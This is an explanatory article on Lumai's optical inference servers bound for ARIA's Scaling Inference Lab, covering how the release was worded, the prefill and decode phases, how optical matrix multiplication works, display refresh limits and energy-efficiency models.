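# Lumai's optical inference servers in ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab

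## What was announced, and how a language model uses its hardware

Lumai, an Oxford company, builds servers that run AI models, using light to do much of the arithmetic that silicon chips would otherwise do. According to a press release of 3 November 2026, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public agency that funds ambitious research and development, will install some of these servers in a commercial data centre and test them there. The servers will go into ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab, a testbed for new kinds of AI hardware. CommonAI, a non-profit that builds computing infrastructure for its members to share, runs the Lab.

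Lumai says it spun out of optics research at the University of Oxford in 2021. In April 2026 it launched a server called Iris Nova, which it offers to customers for evaluation. The fullest public text of the November release is Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, which uses the family name, Lumai Iris, for the machines bound for the Lab. They will be the Lab's first optical inference platform, where inference means running a trained AI model to produce answers.

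### The wording of the release and the state of the project

Lumai appears to have issued the release, since it has an Oxford dateline and went out through the distribution service PR Newswire. The release includes statements from David Lewis, ARIA's chief science and technology officer, and Gavin Ferris, CommonAI's chief executive.

In the announcement's headline, ARIA's Lab "deploys" Lumai's technology, but in the text ARIA "will deploy" it and "will onboard" the servers. Headline writers often put plans in the present tense. SiliconANGLE's *Oriole Networks deploys photonic AI network in first commercial rollout with AMD* (2026), about an earlier project at the Lab, does the same, though in its text Oriole, a networking start-up, "will deploy" its system. Anyone who saw only the two headlines would think both systems were already running. Oriole's equipment uses light to carry data between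 conventional processors, whereas Lumai's servers use light to do the calculating, hence the phrase "optical inference platform".

Xianxin Guo, Lumai's co-founder and chief executive, said that the collaboration "validates our roadmap", a stronger claim than the surrounding text makes. The trial has yet to start, so it cannot have validated anything. Lewis was more guarded. He called Lumai's machine "the most mature optical compute platform we evaluated", but described its efficiency as a potential that the Lab would test at the scale of a rack. A rack is a full cabinet of servers with its own power, network and cooling. Lumai states its headline figure, a 90% cut in data-centre power, as fact in the subheading but describes it as a "potential" cut in the body.

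ARIA's programme page, *Scaling Compute*, reproduces the release's headline, including the word "deploys", and its subheading. It does not reproduce the phrase "in a world first", which opens the body of the release. That phrase should be read narrowly, because Optics and Photonics News' *German Supercomputing Center Deploys World's First Photonic AI Processor* reports an earlier "world-first" at a computing centre near Munich.

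There is no public sign that any of the servers are running yet. ARIA lists Lumai as the technology partner for the Lab's Cluster 4, "Optical Computing", but does not report a server installed or in use. The cluster looks like a recent addition, because ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026), an article of 10 September, described Clusters 1 to 3 and did not mention Lumai. Lumai's home page repeats the "deploys" headline and adds nothing about progress at the Lab. The choice of host is also recent. Kao Data (2026), a data-centre operator, announced on 21 October, thirteen days before the Lumai release, that CommonAI had picked it to host the Lab. As of early December 2026, ARIA has publicly committed to installing and testing the servers, but there are no results.

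### What a model does when it answers

When CommonAI launched the project with ARIA in February, it said the laboratory was devoted to inference because inference accounts for most of AI's computing cost and energy use (CommonAI, 2026). A developer trains a model once or a few times, but the model runs again for every question users ask.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The software turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a long series of layers. Each layer holds large tables of numbers called weights, which are set during training and don't change during inference. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

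Most of the computation inside the layers is one operation, matrix-vector multiplication: multiply a list of inputs by a table of weights and sum the results. Take two inputs, 3 and 2, and a table with two columns of weights, the first holding 4 and 1, the second 5 and 6. The first output is 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14, and the second is 3 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 27. In general, with inputs *x* and weights *W*, the output in position *j* is

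*y*ⱼ = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ

Every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition to a running total, so engineers count two operations per weight.

Real tables are far larger. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (Bagchi, Pietrak and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model whose vectors have 12,288 numbers. Each layer of the model includes a table with 12,288 rows and 24,576 columns, or about 302 million weights. Passing one token through this table takes about 604 million operations.

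That table produces two vectors for each token, a key and a value. The model uses them to relate a token to the ones before it, in a step called attention. It computes a query from the newest token's vector, compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens to calculate how much each one matters, and blends their values in those proportions. Since the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, the machine computes them once and keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache.

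### Prefill and decode

A language model produces an answer in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the machine can fetch a table of weights and apply it to every token's vector before moving to the next table. This phase fills the key-value cache and ends with the first token of the answer. The user experiences it as the pause before any text appears.

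During decode, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the machine cannot start on it until they are done. For every new token, it must go through all the weights and the cache again to process a single vector.

Both phases use the same mathematics, but they differ in how many operations the processor does for each byte it reads. Most AI models today run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which keep weights in memory chips beside the processor. Suppose each weight takes one byte (8 bits). In decode with a single user, the processor reads a weight and uses it once, for one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per byte. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens, it reads the same weight once and uses it 4,096 times, which makes 8,192 operations per byte.

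Whether these numbers are high or low depends on the chip. Dividing the operations a GPU can do per second by the bytes it can read per second gives the number of operations per byte at which its arithmetic units and memory are equally busy. Bagchi and colleagues put this balance at 412 to 911 for current Nvidia GPUs, at peak 8-bit speeds. Below it, the arithmetic units are idle some of the time because data arrives too slowly, and above it, the memory is idle some of the time. Decode for one user, at 2 operations per byte, is below the balance by a factor of at least 200. Prefill of the long prompt, at 8,192, is about nine times the upper figure.

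Times make the gap easier to see. One of the GPUs in the paper, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, has a peak of 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and reads 8 trillion bytes per second, a balance of 625. For the table of 302 million weights above, the peak rates give:

| | Decode, one user | Prefill, 4,096-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per byte of weights | 2 | 8,192 |
| Time to read the weights | 38 microseconds | 38 microseconds |
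| Time for the arithmetic | 0.12 microseconds | 495 microseconds |

A processor with infinitely fast arithmetic would save almost no time in the first case but would cut the time to less than a tenth in the second. A machine like Lumai's, whose strength is arithmetic, could therefore help in the second case.

The example leaves out reading the input vectors and writing the results. If those also pass through memory at one byte per number, the prefill figure falls from 8,192 to about 5,500 operations per byte. The example also assumes peak rates, which no GPU reaches in practice. Both corrections are far too small to change which phase is limited by arithmetic and which by memory, but a short prompt can change it. A 50-token question gives only 100 operations per byte, so memory limits its prefill as well as its decode. On these GPUs, the limit shifts from memory to arithmetic at prompts of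 roughly 200 to 450 tokens. Prefill is therefore limited by arithmetic, as is usually stated, for long documents, long conversations and large bodies of code, but not for a short question that a machine processes alone.

### Batching, and its limit

Operators of AI services usually process requests from many users together in a batch, so that each weight read from memory is used for all of them. In decode, a batch of 100 users raises the figure from 2 to 200 operations per byte. By the same division as before, a batch of about 200 to 450 users would bring a GPU into balance, counting only the weights.

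The key-value cache limits the benefit of batching. Users share the weights, but each has a separate cache, and the machine reads all of it to produce that user's next token. Attention therefore does about 2 operations per byte of cache, whatever the batch size. In Bagchi and colleagues' example model, each token in the conversation adds 24,576 bytes to the cache in each layer, at one byte per number. After 32,768 tokens, one user's cache takes up about 805 million bytes per layer, more than two and a half times the size of the table of weights in the example. Many newer models store less because several parts of the attention step share keys and values, but the cache still grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users. Adding users makes better use of the weights but also adds more cache to read, and the caches of a large batch may not fit into memory.

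One response is to store less in memory and compute more. Keys and values both come from the same input vector, which takes half the space of the two together, so a machine could store only that vector and recompute the keys and values when it needs them. This isn't worthwhile on a GPU. Bagchi and colleagues calculate that a Blackwell Ultra would fetch one token's stored vector in 1.54 nanoseconds and then need 121 nanoseconds, 79 times as long, to recompute its key and value. They propose using optical hardware for the recomputation, and report that the attention part of decode would then run 1.92 to 1.99 times as fast as on an ideal GPU with the same memory speed, for conversations of 32,000 tokens. Halving the data read allows a speedup of 2 times at most. Two of the paper's authors, Jakub Pietrak and James Spall, work at Lumai, so the company evidently has an interest in decode too. But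 the proposed design is for a different machine, and the release for the ARIA trial describes Iris as hardware for prefill.

### Two phases on two kinds of machine

A chip designer has to divide limited silicon area and power between arithmetic units and connections to memory. Prefill needs more arithmetic and decode needs more memory speed, so a division that suits one phase leaves the other short. Lumai's slogan is that "one chip can't optimize for both". The company has a commercial interest in that claim, and GPUs run both phases every day. The table above supports the weaker claim that a single chip will have one of its two main resources underused in each phase.

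Scheduling gives operators a second reason to separate prefill from decode. When a long prompt arrives at a machine that is generating answers for other users, either those answers stall while the machine processes the prompt, or the new prompt waits. With separate machines, a prefill server can process prompts as they arrive while a decode server generates text at a steady pace. The prefill server must then send the key-value cache it has built to the decode server. For the example model and its 4,096-token prompt, the cache is about 100 million bytes per layer, and large models have dozens of layers, so any split system needs a fast network.

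Most makers of specialised inference chips have lately concentrated on decode, according to the release in Photonics Online. Lumai instead targets prefill, and presents Iris as a complement to conventional chips rather than a replacement. The optical server would process the prompt, and conventional chips would generate the answer. The power this could save depends on how much of a service's power goes to prefill. If the share were 60%, an optical server that used no power at all would still leave the other 40%. The share varies widely between services. One that summarises long reports does most of its work on prompts, while one that writes long answers to short questions does most of it on decode.

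Prefill also suits the way such a machine handles its weights. In *Lumai's free-space bet on optical inference*, Harold interviewed Phillip Burr, the company's head of product, about the choice of prefill and why batch size matters. Bagchi and colleagues give the technical reason for both. In this type of optical hardware, loading a new table of weights is slow because tiny mirrors have to move and settle, but sending new input vectors through a loaded table is very fast. With a prompt of thousands of tokens, the machine can load a table once and then stream vectors through it. In decode for a single user, a machine too small to hold the whole model would have to move its mirrors again for every vector.

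## How the machine multiplies a matrix with light

Lumai has published only an outline of the optics inside Iris, so most of the detail has to come from its founders' university research, a patent application, and the design by Bagchi and colleagues, which does not describe a Lumai product. All of these use free-space optics, in which light travels through open space between lenses and displays, much as it does in a film projector.

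### One multiplication, step by step

The simplest version uses brightness to represent numbers. Each number in the input vector sets the brightness of one light source. A cylindrical lens, which curves in only one direction, spreads the source's beam into a line across one row of pixels on a display called a spatial light modulator. Each pixel holds a weight. A pixel set to 0.4 passes on 40% of the light that reaches it, so the light leaving the pixel is proportional to the input times the weight. A second cylindrical lens, at right angles to the first, brings the light from each column of pixels together on one detector. The detector measures the sum of the products for that column, which is one number in the output vector.

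The earlier example had inputs 3 and 2, and a table with 4 and 5 in its first row and 1 and 6 in its second. To run it, the machine first divides every weight by 10, because a pixel cannot pass on more light than it receives. Each beam also covers two pixels, so each pixel receives half of the beam's light.

| | Light reaching each pixel | Leaves pixel in column 1 | Leaves pixel in column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
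| First beam, brightness 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Second beam, brightness 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60 |
| Total at the detector | | 0.70 | 1.35 |

The electronics multiply the two readings by 20 to undo the division by 10 and the halving of the beams. This gives the right answers, 14 and 27.

All four multiplications happen at once as the light crosses the machine, and a bigger display does more in the same time. Parmigiani and Chu (2024) presented a similar machine at Microsoft. It uses micro-LEDs as light sources, a projector chip with four million pixels to hold the matrix, and the kind of sensor found in a smartphone camera as the detector. In theory it can do four million multiplications when light bounces off the chip.

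*Fully reconfigurable coherent optical vector-matrix multiplication* (Spall, Guo and colleagues, 2020) traces most free-space designs to the Stanford multiplier of 1978. That machine could use a photographic transparency for its matrix, in which case changing the weights meant replacing the transparency. Spall and Guo, who did this work at Oxford and later co-founded Lumai, used programmable displays instead.

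The computer around the optics works with digital numbers, so the machine needs converters at both ends. In the design by Bagchi and colleagues, a circuit turns each input number into a voltage, which drives a modulator that sets the light in one channel. At the other end, a photodetector turns the light into a current, an amplifier strengthens the signal, and another circuit rounds it to a digital number. A matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns needs 2,048 conversions on the way in and 2,048 on the way out. In between, the light does about 4.2 million multiplications and as many additions, or roughly 2,000 operations per conversion, compared with two in the 2-by-2 example. The approach depends on a large matrix because the converters use far more energy than the optics. On its web page *The Power Of Optical Compute*, Lumai likewise promises an "extremely wide interface" that spreads the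 overhead of conversion.

### Negative numbers

Language models contain many negative weights and inputs, but brightness can't be negative, so a machine that uses only brightness has to calculate the positive and negative parts separately. If the inputs are still 3 and 2 but the table now has 4 and −5 in its first row and −1 and 6 in its second, the correct outputs are 10 and −3. The machine puts the positive weights in one table and the sizes of the negative weights in another, with zeros in the gaps. The first table gives 12 and 12, the second gives 2 and 15, and the electronics subtract to get 10 and −3.

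This takes two multiplications, one after the other or on two sets of pixels. If the inputs can also be negative, the machine has to split them too, and the two multiplications become four. A method that needs fewer multiplications is to add 5 to every weight, so that none is negative, and afterwards subtract 5 times the sum of the inputs. The optics would then output 35 and 22, and subtracting 25 from each again gives 10 and −3. This method requires more precision from the detector, which has to measure a large number accurately to recover a small difference.

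Coherent light offers another way. In a laser beam the waves keep a steady rhythm, so it makes sense to ask whether two beams from the same laser are in step. Shifting a wave by half a wavelength turns its crests into troughs, which amounts to multiplying it by −1. A coherent machine uses the height of the wave to represent the size of a number and the phase, meaning the position of the crests, to represent its sign. Where positive and negative products meet, their waves partly cancel, and the subtraction happens in the light itself. In the scheme of Spall and colleagues, the light arriving at output *j* has the field

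*E*ⱼ = *E*₀ Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ

where *E*₀ is the field of the laser beam before it meets the displays, *x* is the input vector and *W* is the table of weights. Apart from the factor *E*₀, this is the matrix-vector multiplication itself, with the signs included. The lens and a narrow slit behind it do the adding: the slit admits only the light at the centre of the focus, where the contributions from all the pixels in the sum combine.

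The detector responds to the square of the field, so fields of 3 and −3 both read as 9. Mixing in a reference beam of known strength makes it possible to tell them apart. With a reference of 20, an output of 10 gives a reading of 30² = 900 and an output of −3 gives 17² = 289. The electronics take the square roots and subtract 20 to recover both numbers with their signs. Spall and colleagues used a slower method in their experiment. They kept one row of the pattern constant as a reference, swept a mirror back and forth, and worked out from the bands of light and dark whether each output was in step with the reference row. They noted that a reference beam with a locked phase would need only one measurement.

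Coherent light therefore avoids the repeated multiplications, but the waves have to stay in phase throughout the machine. If the length of one path drifts by a fraction of a micrometre, that is enough to spoil the result. Such drift is manageable on a laboratory bench but is likely to be harder to control in a server rack cooled by fans.

### What is public about Lumai's version

Public accounts disagree about which of these methods Iris uses. According to the November release in Photonics Online, numbers are "encoded as light intensity", which is the brightness method. Three years earlier, in RTInsights' *Speed, Sustainability, Scale* (2023), Guo instead attributed the multiplication to "interference and diffraction", and useful interference needs coherent light. The design by Bagchi and colleagues also uses coherent light. It splits one laser into 2,048 channels and gives each channel a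 signed number.

The patent application, *Optical Multiplication System and Optical Multiplication Method* (2025), does not settle the matter, because it covers both a coherent source with detection by interference and an incoherent source with detection by intensity. Optics.org reported in *Photonic computing startup Lumai lands $10M* (2025) that Guo and Spall are both named on it. Patent lawyers tend to cover every option, so the application is weak evidence about any product. Lumai may have moved from coherent light to brightness when it turned a laboratory instrument into a server, or whoever wrote the release may have simplified the description.

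The size of the machine is uncertain too. Harold gives Iris a "native 2048 × 2048 optical matrix", while another figure in circulation is 1,024 laser sources. Both could be right. The machine might split each laser's beam between two modulators, so that 1,024 lasers feed 2,048 inputs. It might send each vector through in two halves and add the results electronically, which would halve its speed. Or the figures might describe different versions of the hardware. Having 1,024 separate lasers would favour the brightness method, because separate lasers do not normally stay in step. The release's "millions of matrix operations in a single optical cycle" fits either figure, because 2,048 inputs would make 4.2 million multiplications per cycle and 1,024 would make 2.1 million.

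### Free-space optics and photonic chips

Most companies and laboratories that compute with light do it on a chip. In this approach, called integrated photonics, light runs through narrow channels etched into silicon, as current runs through wires. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Needs Enormous Computing Power. Could Light-Based Chips Help?*, the approach took off in 2017, when a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described an optical neural network on a silicon chip.

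The basic element of such a chip is an interferometer, which splits a beam between two channels, delays the light in one of them, and recombines the two. The delay determines how much light leaves by each exit, so an adjustable delay can act as a weight. A mesh of interferometers can multiply a vector by a whole matrix, including negative numbers.

Bagchi and colleagues point out that in a mesh for an *n*-by-*n* matrix, the number of devices grows with *n*², and the number that each beam passes through grows with *n*. Every device loses a little light. If the loss were 1% each time, a beam that crossed 64 devices would keep about half its light, while one that crossed 2,048 would keep about a billionth. Larger meshes also have more stray light between channels and need more power to hold millions of delays at their settings. In 2020, the largest matrix that Spall and colleagues could cite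 for a reconfigurable mesh of this kind was 4 by 4, while their own free-space machine reached 56 by 56. Chips have improved since, and designers can avoid the deepest meshes by splitting a large matrix into small blocks, but this requires more conversions for the same amount of arithmetic.

In free space, a beam passes through the same few lenses whether the display has a thousand pixels or four million. Beams can also cross without disturbing one another, which wires on a flat chip cannot do. These two properties make free space a good choice by Lumai for very large matrices.

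But photonic chips have advantages too. A factory prints all the parts of a photonic chip in fixed positions, whereas someone has to align the lenses and displays of a free-space machine and keep them aligned. Spall and colleagues had to correct for the curvature of their displays and still saw distortion, which they put down partly to imperfect lenses. A photonic chip is also much smaller. Importantly, a chip with electrically controlled delays can change its weights far faster than a display can move its mirrors.

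### Peak speed

Bagchi and colleagues call one free-space unit an optical tile. A tile holds a fixed block of weights and multiplies input vectors by it, one vector after another. If the block has *D* rows and *D* columns, each vector meets *D*² weights, and each weight accounts for two operations. The peak speed of the tile, in operations per second, is

*P* = 2 × *N* × *D*² × *f*

Here *f* is the input rate, the number of vectors the modulators can send per second, and *N* is the number of wavelengths. Light of different colours can cross the same display at the same time without mixing, so each colour can carry a different vector. A filter separates the colours again before the light reaches the detectors.

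For *D* = 2,048, one wavelength and 8 billion vectors per second, the formula gives 2 × 4,194,304 × 8,000,000,000, or 67.1 quadrillion operations per second. Eight wavelengths give 536.9 quadrillion. The Blackwell Ultra GPU reaches 5 quadrillion at its peak, and its successor, Rubin, 17.5 quadrillion, so on paper a single tile with one wavelength matches about thirteen Blackwell Ultras or four Rubins. Optics.org's *Photonic computing startup Lumai lands $10M* quoted Lumai's website as giving the technology a "near-term speed limit" of 10¹⁷, or 100 quadrillion, operations per second. A tile of this size with one wavelength would need an input rate of about 12 billion vectors per second to reach that limit.

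At one byte per number, feeding the optics 8 billion vectors of 2,048 numbers every second requires 16.4 trillion bytes, twice what a Blackwell Ultra can read from its memory in that time. Bagchi and colleagues avoid reading from memory at that rate by fetching each batch of inputs once, holding it in fast storage next to the converters, and reusing it for several tiles. Electronics also have to collect the 16.4 trillion numbers that the detectors produce each second.

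The available light also limits *D* and *f*. Each input beam has to cover a whole row of pixels, so doubling *D* halves the light per pixel. Doubling *f* halves the number of photons, the particles of light, in each signal. Photons arrive at random, and the random error in counting them is about one part in the square root of their number, so 10,000 photons give an error of about 1%. Reducing the error to one step in 256, the resolution of an 8-bit number, takes about 65,000. A bigger matrix or a faster input rate at the same precision therefore needs more laser power. Adding wavelengths avoids the problem, since each brings its own light, but each also needs its own modulators and detectors.

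The formula also assumes that a display can hold 2,048 by 2,048 weights. The tile in the paper uses a micromirror device, a display made of tiny mirrors that tilt between two positions, on and off, so a single mirror can't hold a weight of 0.4. Spall and colleagues, who put their input vector on such a device, gave each number a block of mirrors and switched on as many as its value required. With this method, a 4-bit number, which has 16 possible values, needs a block of about 4 by 4 mirrors, and a full tile would need 67 million mirrors. The displays that Spall and colleagues considered current in 2020 had about two million pixels.

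The machine could instead use one mirror per weight, show the four binary digits of the weights as four successive patterns, and combine the results electronically. That would cut the peak from 67.1 to 16.8 quadrillion operations per second, slightly less than a Rubin GPU. Bagchi and colleagues describe *D* = 2,048 as a "design target" and say that it does not match any commercial micromirror device. Burr (2026) writes in *What Happens in Prefill?*, a post on the company's blog, that Iris works with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. How its display represents them is not public, and the display may not use micromirrors.

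### The time it takes to change the weights

A tile reaches its peak speed only while its weights stay fixed, and the mirrors are slow to change. A Blackwell Ultra's memory could deliver a block of 4.2 million one-byte weights in about half a microsecond, but the mirrors take perhaps a hundred times as long to update.

Spall (2026) explains in *Why Disaggregated Inference Needs Two Different Solutions* that Iris breaks a large multiplication into vector-matrix steps and completes each step in one optical cycle, here meaning the interval between one input vector and the next. The optics stay busy while the next block loads only if the prompt contains enough vectors.

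Lumai has not published the figures for Iris, so this example is illustrative. Suppose a tile of the size above takes in 8 billion vectors per second and its display refreshes 20,000 times per second, the top rate that Spall and colleagues gave in 2020 for commercial micromirror devices. Suppose also that each refresh loads a complete block of weights, and that the tile has two displays, as in the design by Bagchi and colleagues, so one can load while the other works. Each load takes 50 microseconds, but a batch of 32,768 tokens passes through in 4.1 microseconds. The optics are then idle for about 46 microseconds. They are busy about 8% of the time, and the tile averages 5.5 quadrillion operations per second, close to the peak of one Blackwell Ultra. Without the second display, the average would be 5.1 quadrillion.

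The patent application gives slower figures. In *Optical Multiplication System and Optical Multiplication Method*, micromirror devices reach 10,000 refreshes per second, and liquid-crystal displays, which can set intermediate values more easily, typically manage 50 to 60. For the same batch of 32,768 tokens, the three rates give:

| Refreshes per second | Time to load a block | Share of time optics are busy | Average speed, quadrillion operations per second | Tokens per load for full use |
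|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50 microseconds | 8% | 5.5 | 400,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 microseconds | 4% | 2.7 | 800,000 |
| 60 | 16.7 milliseconds | 0.02% | 0.016 | 133 million |

A liquid-crystal display is unsuitable for a tile that has to keep changing its weights. Micromirrors give a respectable average speed, though one far below the peak. A faster input rate would not raise that average, because below full use it depends only on the size of the block, the refresh rate and the number of tokens per load.

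A larger batch would use more of the tile's capacity. At 20,000 refreshes per second, keeping the tile fully busy takes 400,000 tokens per load, or about a hundred prompts of 4,096 tokens. A busy service could gather that many prompts, but its users would have to wait. A model with 175 billion weights fills about 42,000 blocks, and a single tile would need about 2.1 seconds to load them all in turn, even to process a ten-word question. If 72 tiles split the blocks and loaded them at the same time, the wait would drop to about 30 milliseconds.

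Keeping the optics busy is harder with the many large models that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the available experts, or groups of weight tables. If a model sends each token to one-sixteenth of its experts, a batch of 32,768 tokens gives each expert only about 2,048, and the optics would be busy about 0.5% of the time. Spall acknowledges the issue but argues that the case for optics still holds if the expert layers are large and enough requests arrive at once to keep every expert supplied.

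The alternative is to use so many tiles that the weights rarely have to move. Bagchi and colleagues do this for their example model's key-value table, dividing its 12,288 rows and 24,576 columns into a 6 by 12 grid of blocks and giving each block its own tile. Each tile produces only part of the final sum, so electronics add up the parts. The 72 tiles share six sets of input converters, but each tile has its own 2,048 detectors, for a total of about 147,000 for one table in one layer. The displays still have to change when the model moves on to the next layer, but if the text is long enough, the second display in each tile can load the next layer's weights while the first is in use. Holding every layer of the model at once would take the full 42,000 tiles.

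Slow loading also limits which parts of the computation a tile can do. The keys used in attention differ for every prompt, so the machine would have to load them onto the display as if they were weights, use them for one prompt and then discard them. Bagchi and colleagues leave attention to digital circuits. Iris may well do the same, since Guo told Nenni (2026), in *CEO Interview with Xianxin Guo of Lumai*, that the optics work "alongside a standard digital chip". Burr notes that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, so the long prompts that keep a tile busiest also leave the most work for the digital circuits.

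Lumai has not published the refresh rate of its displays, which would show how serious the limit is for Iris. Its website mentions "high optical clock speeds", but these concern the inputs, and Guo's interview with Nenni does not cover the displays. The closest company figure is the 10,000 refreshes per second in the patent application, which describes a different machine. That machine also puts its inputs on a display, and a deflector sweeps a beam across them row by row. With the application's typical values, it processes a million vectors per second, 100 times as many as a display alone. The modulators in the design by Bagchi and colleagues process 8,000 times as many as that machine. Burr writes that Iris uses components derived from data-centre communications equipment, which suggests that it has similarly fast modulators. These would speed up the inputs but not the weights.

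## What energy models predict

Lumai's main promise is lower electricity use rather than higher speed. Much of the public evidence on energy use comes from models, in which researchers list a machine's parts, use published data to estimate how much energy each one uses, and add up the total for a task. Most of these models rely on the same argument about size.

### Why a wider tile should use less energy

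An optical tile of width *D* needs *D* conversions at each end. Let *E*ᵢₙ be the energy needed to fetch one input from nearby memory and turn it into light, and *E*ₒᵤₜ the energy needed to detect one output, turn it into a digital number and store it. If the light itself cost nothing, one pass through the tile would use *D* × (*E*ᵢₙ + *E*ₒᵤₜ) for 2*D*² operations, so each operation would use

*e* = (*E*ᵢₙ + *E*ₒᵤₜ) / 2*D*

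Doubling the width doubles the number of conversions but quadruples the number of operations, so *e* halves. On a conventional chip, transistors switch for every multiplication, and the energy per operation stays roughly the same however large the matrix is.

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Transformers*, collected component costs that give a numerical case. An input costs about 12.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), of which 10 go to the converter and nearly all the rest to reading memory. An output costs about 8.0 picojoules: 2.4 for the amplifier, 3.2 for the converter and 2.4 for storing the result. Together they come to 20.4 picojoules. In femtojoules, which are thousandths of a picojoule, the formula gives:

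| Tile width | Conversions per pass | Operations per pass | Energy per operation, femtojoules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 128 | 1,270 |
| 64 | 128 | 8,192 | 159 |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 8.4 million | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 million | 1.0 |

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU has a rated power of 1,400 watts and a peak speed of 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, or 280 femtojoules per operation. A tile narrower than about 36 would use more energy per operation than the GPU, while a tile 2,048 wide would use 5.0 femtojoules, less than a fiftieth of the GPU's figure. Engineers often quote the inverse, trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), which is 3.6 for the GPU and about 200 for the wider tile. However, the GPU figure covers a whole module with its memory, while the tile figure covers only the conversions and a small memory beside them.

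### Costs that limit the gain

Producing the light takes energy, and a wider tile or a faster input rate leaves less light for each weight. Widening the tile does limited harm to an output's precision, because that depends on the total light from a whole column of weights. Anderson and colleagues simulated language models of different widths and found that the photons needed per multiplication were almost inversely proportional to the width. Their smallest model, 192 numbers wide, needed 1,500 photons per multiplication, or 288,000 per output. Those 288,000 photons carry about 0.05 picojoules, compared with 20.4 picojoules for the electronics.

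Laser energy matters more once losses and precision are taken into account. If only 1% of the laser's electricity reached the tile as useful light, the laser would use 4.6 picojoules per output. If the random arrival of photons limits precision, each extra bit takes four times as much light. Two more bits would then raise the laser's use to 74 picojoules per output, far more than all the electronics in the example. Widening a tile therefore takes little extra energy only if the model works well with low-precision arithmetic.

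Weights also have to be read from memory, and the width of the tile does not change the energy needed to read each one. *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (Na, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy of reading current high-bandwidth memory at 3.4 picojoules per bit, or 27 picojoules for a one-byte weight. Divided among the operations that use each weight, this adds 3.3 femtojoules per operation in prefill of a 4,096-token prompt, but 13,600 in decode for a single user. A GPU has to read the same weights, so this added energy reduces the relative advantage of optics in prefill and nearly eliminates it in decode.

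Leaving out memory power can make a design look much more efficient than it is. Na and colleagues, most of whom work at the Taiwanese company Artilux, modelled a chip with 2,048 by 3,072 light emitters and detectors. They calculated an efficiency of 74 TOPS/W at 172 watts, excluding the power used by the memory chips. The converters need 5.12 trillion bytes of data per second. At 3.4 picojoules per bit, supplying it would add about 139 watts and lower the efficiency to about 40 TOPS/W. That is still much more efficient than a GPU, but only a little more than half the published figure.

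Optical hardware also doesn't reduce the energy used by the digital parts of a language model, such as attention and the rescaling of numbers between layers. These parts account for a larger share of the remaining energy use as the tile gets wider.

### The case against: converters

The main objection to optical computing is that data starts and ends as electronic signals, so the converters use up the energy that light saves. In *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) simulated three kinds of photonic chip, including their converters, memory and lasers. They varied the size of the optical core, the number of wavelengths, the precision and the clock speed. Throughout, converting signals into light, mainly in the input converters and modulators, used more energy than the lasers or moving data did.

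They started with an 8-by-8 core, which does only about 8 operations per conversion, compared with about 2,000 for a tile of 2,048. Efficiency generally rose as they enlarged the core, as the formula predicts. It fell steeply as they raised the precision, because in their model a converter's power doubles with each extra bit. They call this a "precision wall".

A machine can save energy even if converters use a large share of what it consumes. Chen, Najafi and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Bound Transformers*, modelled a photonic chip for analysing images and found that the output converters used the most energy, but the chip's total energy per image was still between a seventh and a quarter of their figure for Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. Similarly, electronics use nearly all the modelled energy of the tile of 2,048, but the total per operation is small.

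Designers can answer this objection by reducing the conversion energy per multiplication. They can use a larger matrix, so that each conversion serves more multiplications. They can also lower the precision, since a 4-bit converter uses a sixteenth of the power of an 8-bit one at the same speed under Zhu and colleagues' formula. A third option is to arrange the calculation so that data crosses between electronics and light less often. One of the three simulated chips was designed to reduce conversion and data movement, and in simulation it was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200.

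The first of these answers has a limit. Once a model is wider than the tile, widening it more brings no further saving, because each block of weights needs its own conversions. A model 12,288 numbers wide, run on tiles 2,048 wide, needs six times as many conversions per operation as it would on a single tile of the model's full width.

### A forecast from 2023

*Optical Transformers* applied the scaling argument to complete language models. Anderson and colleagues, at Cornell University and NTT Research, took about 10,000 sample calculations from each of several parts of a small language model. They ran these one at a time on an optical bench made from a smartphone display, a liquid-crystal modulator and a scientific camera, and a computer added up the products. They then added the errors they saw to simulations of whole models, which still predicted text nearly as well as digital versions.

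They then estimated the energy of larger models. If *n* tokens pass through a table with *d* rows and *k* columns, their formula for the total is

*E* = (*nd* + *dk*) *E*ₗₒₐ + *nk* *E*ₒᵤₜ + *ndk* *E*ₒₚₜ

Here *E*ₗₒₐ is the energy needed to load one number, whether an input or a weight, and *E*ₒₚₜ is the energy of the light for one multiplication. The number of multiplications, *ndk*, grows faster than the number of values going in or out. Under this formula, optical processing is therefore most energy-efficient with large tables and many tokens, as long as the light for each multiplication takes little energy.

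For small models, the forecast was that optics would be roughly as energy-efficient as GPUs. For MT-NLG, which has 530 billion weights and was one of the largest models of its day, optics were predicted to be about 140 times more efficient than the A100. For a hypothetical model with 4 quadrillion weights, the predicted advantage was more than 8,000 times.

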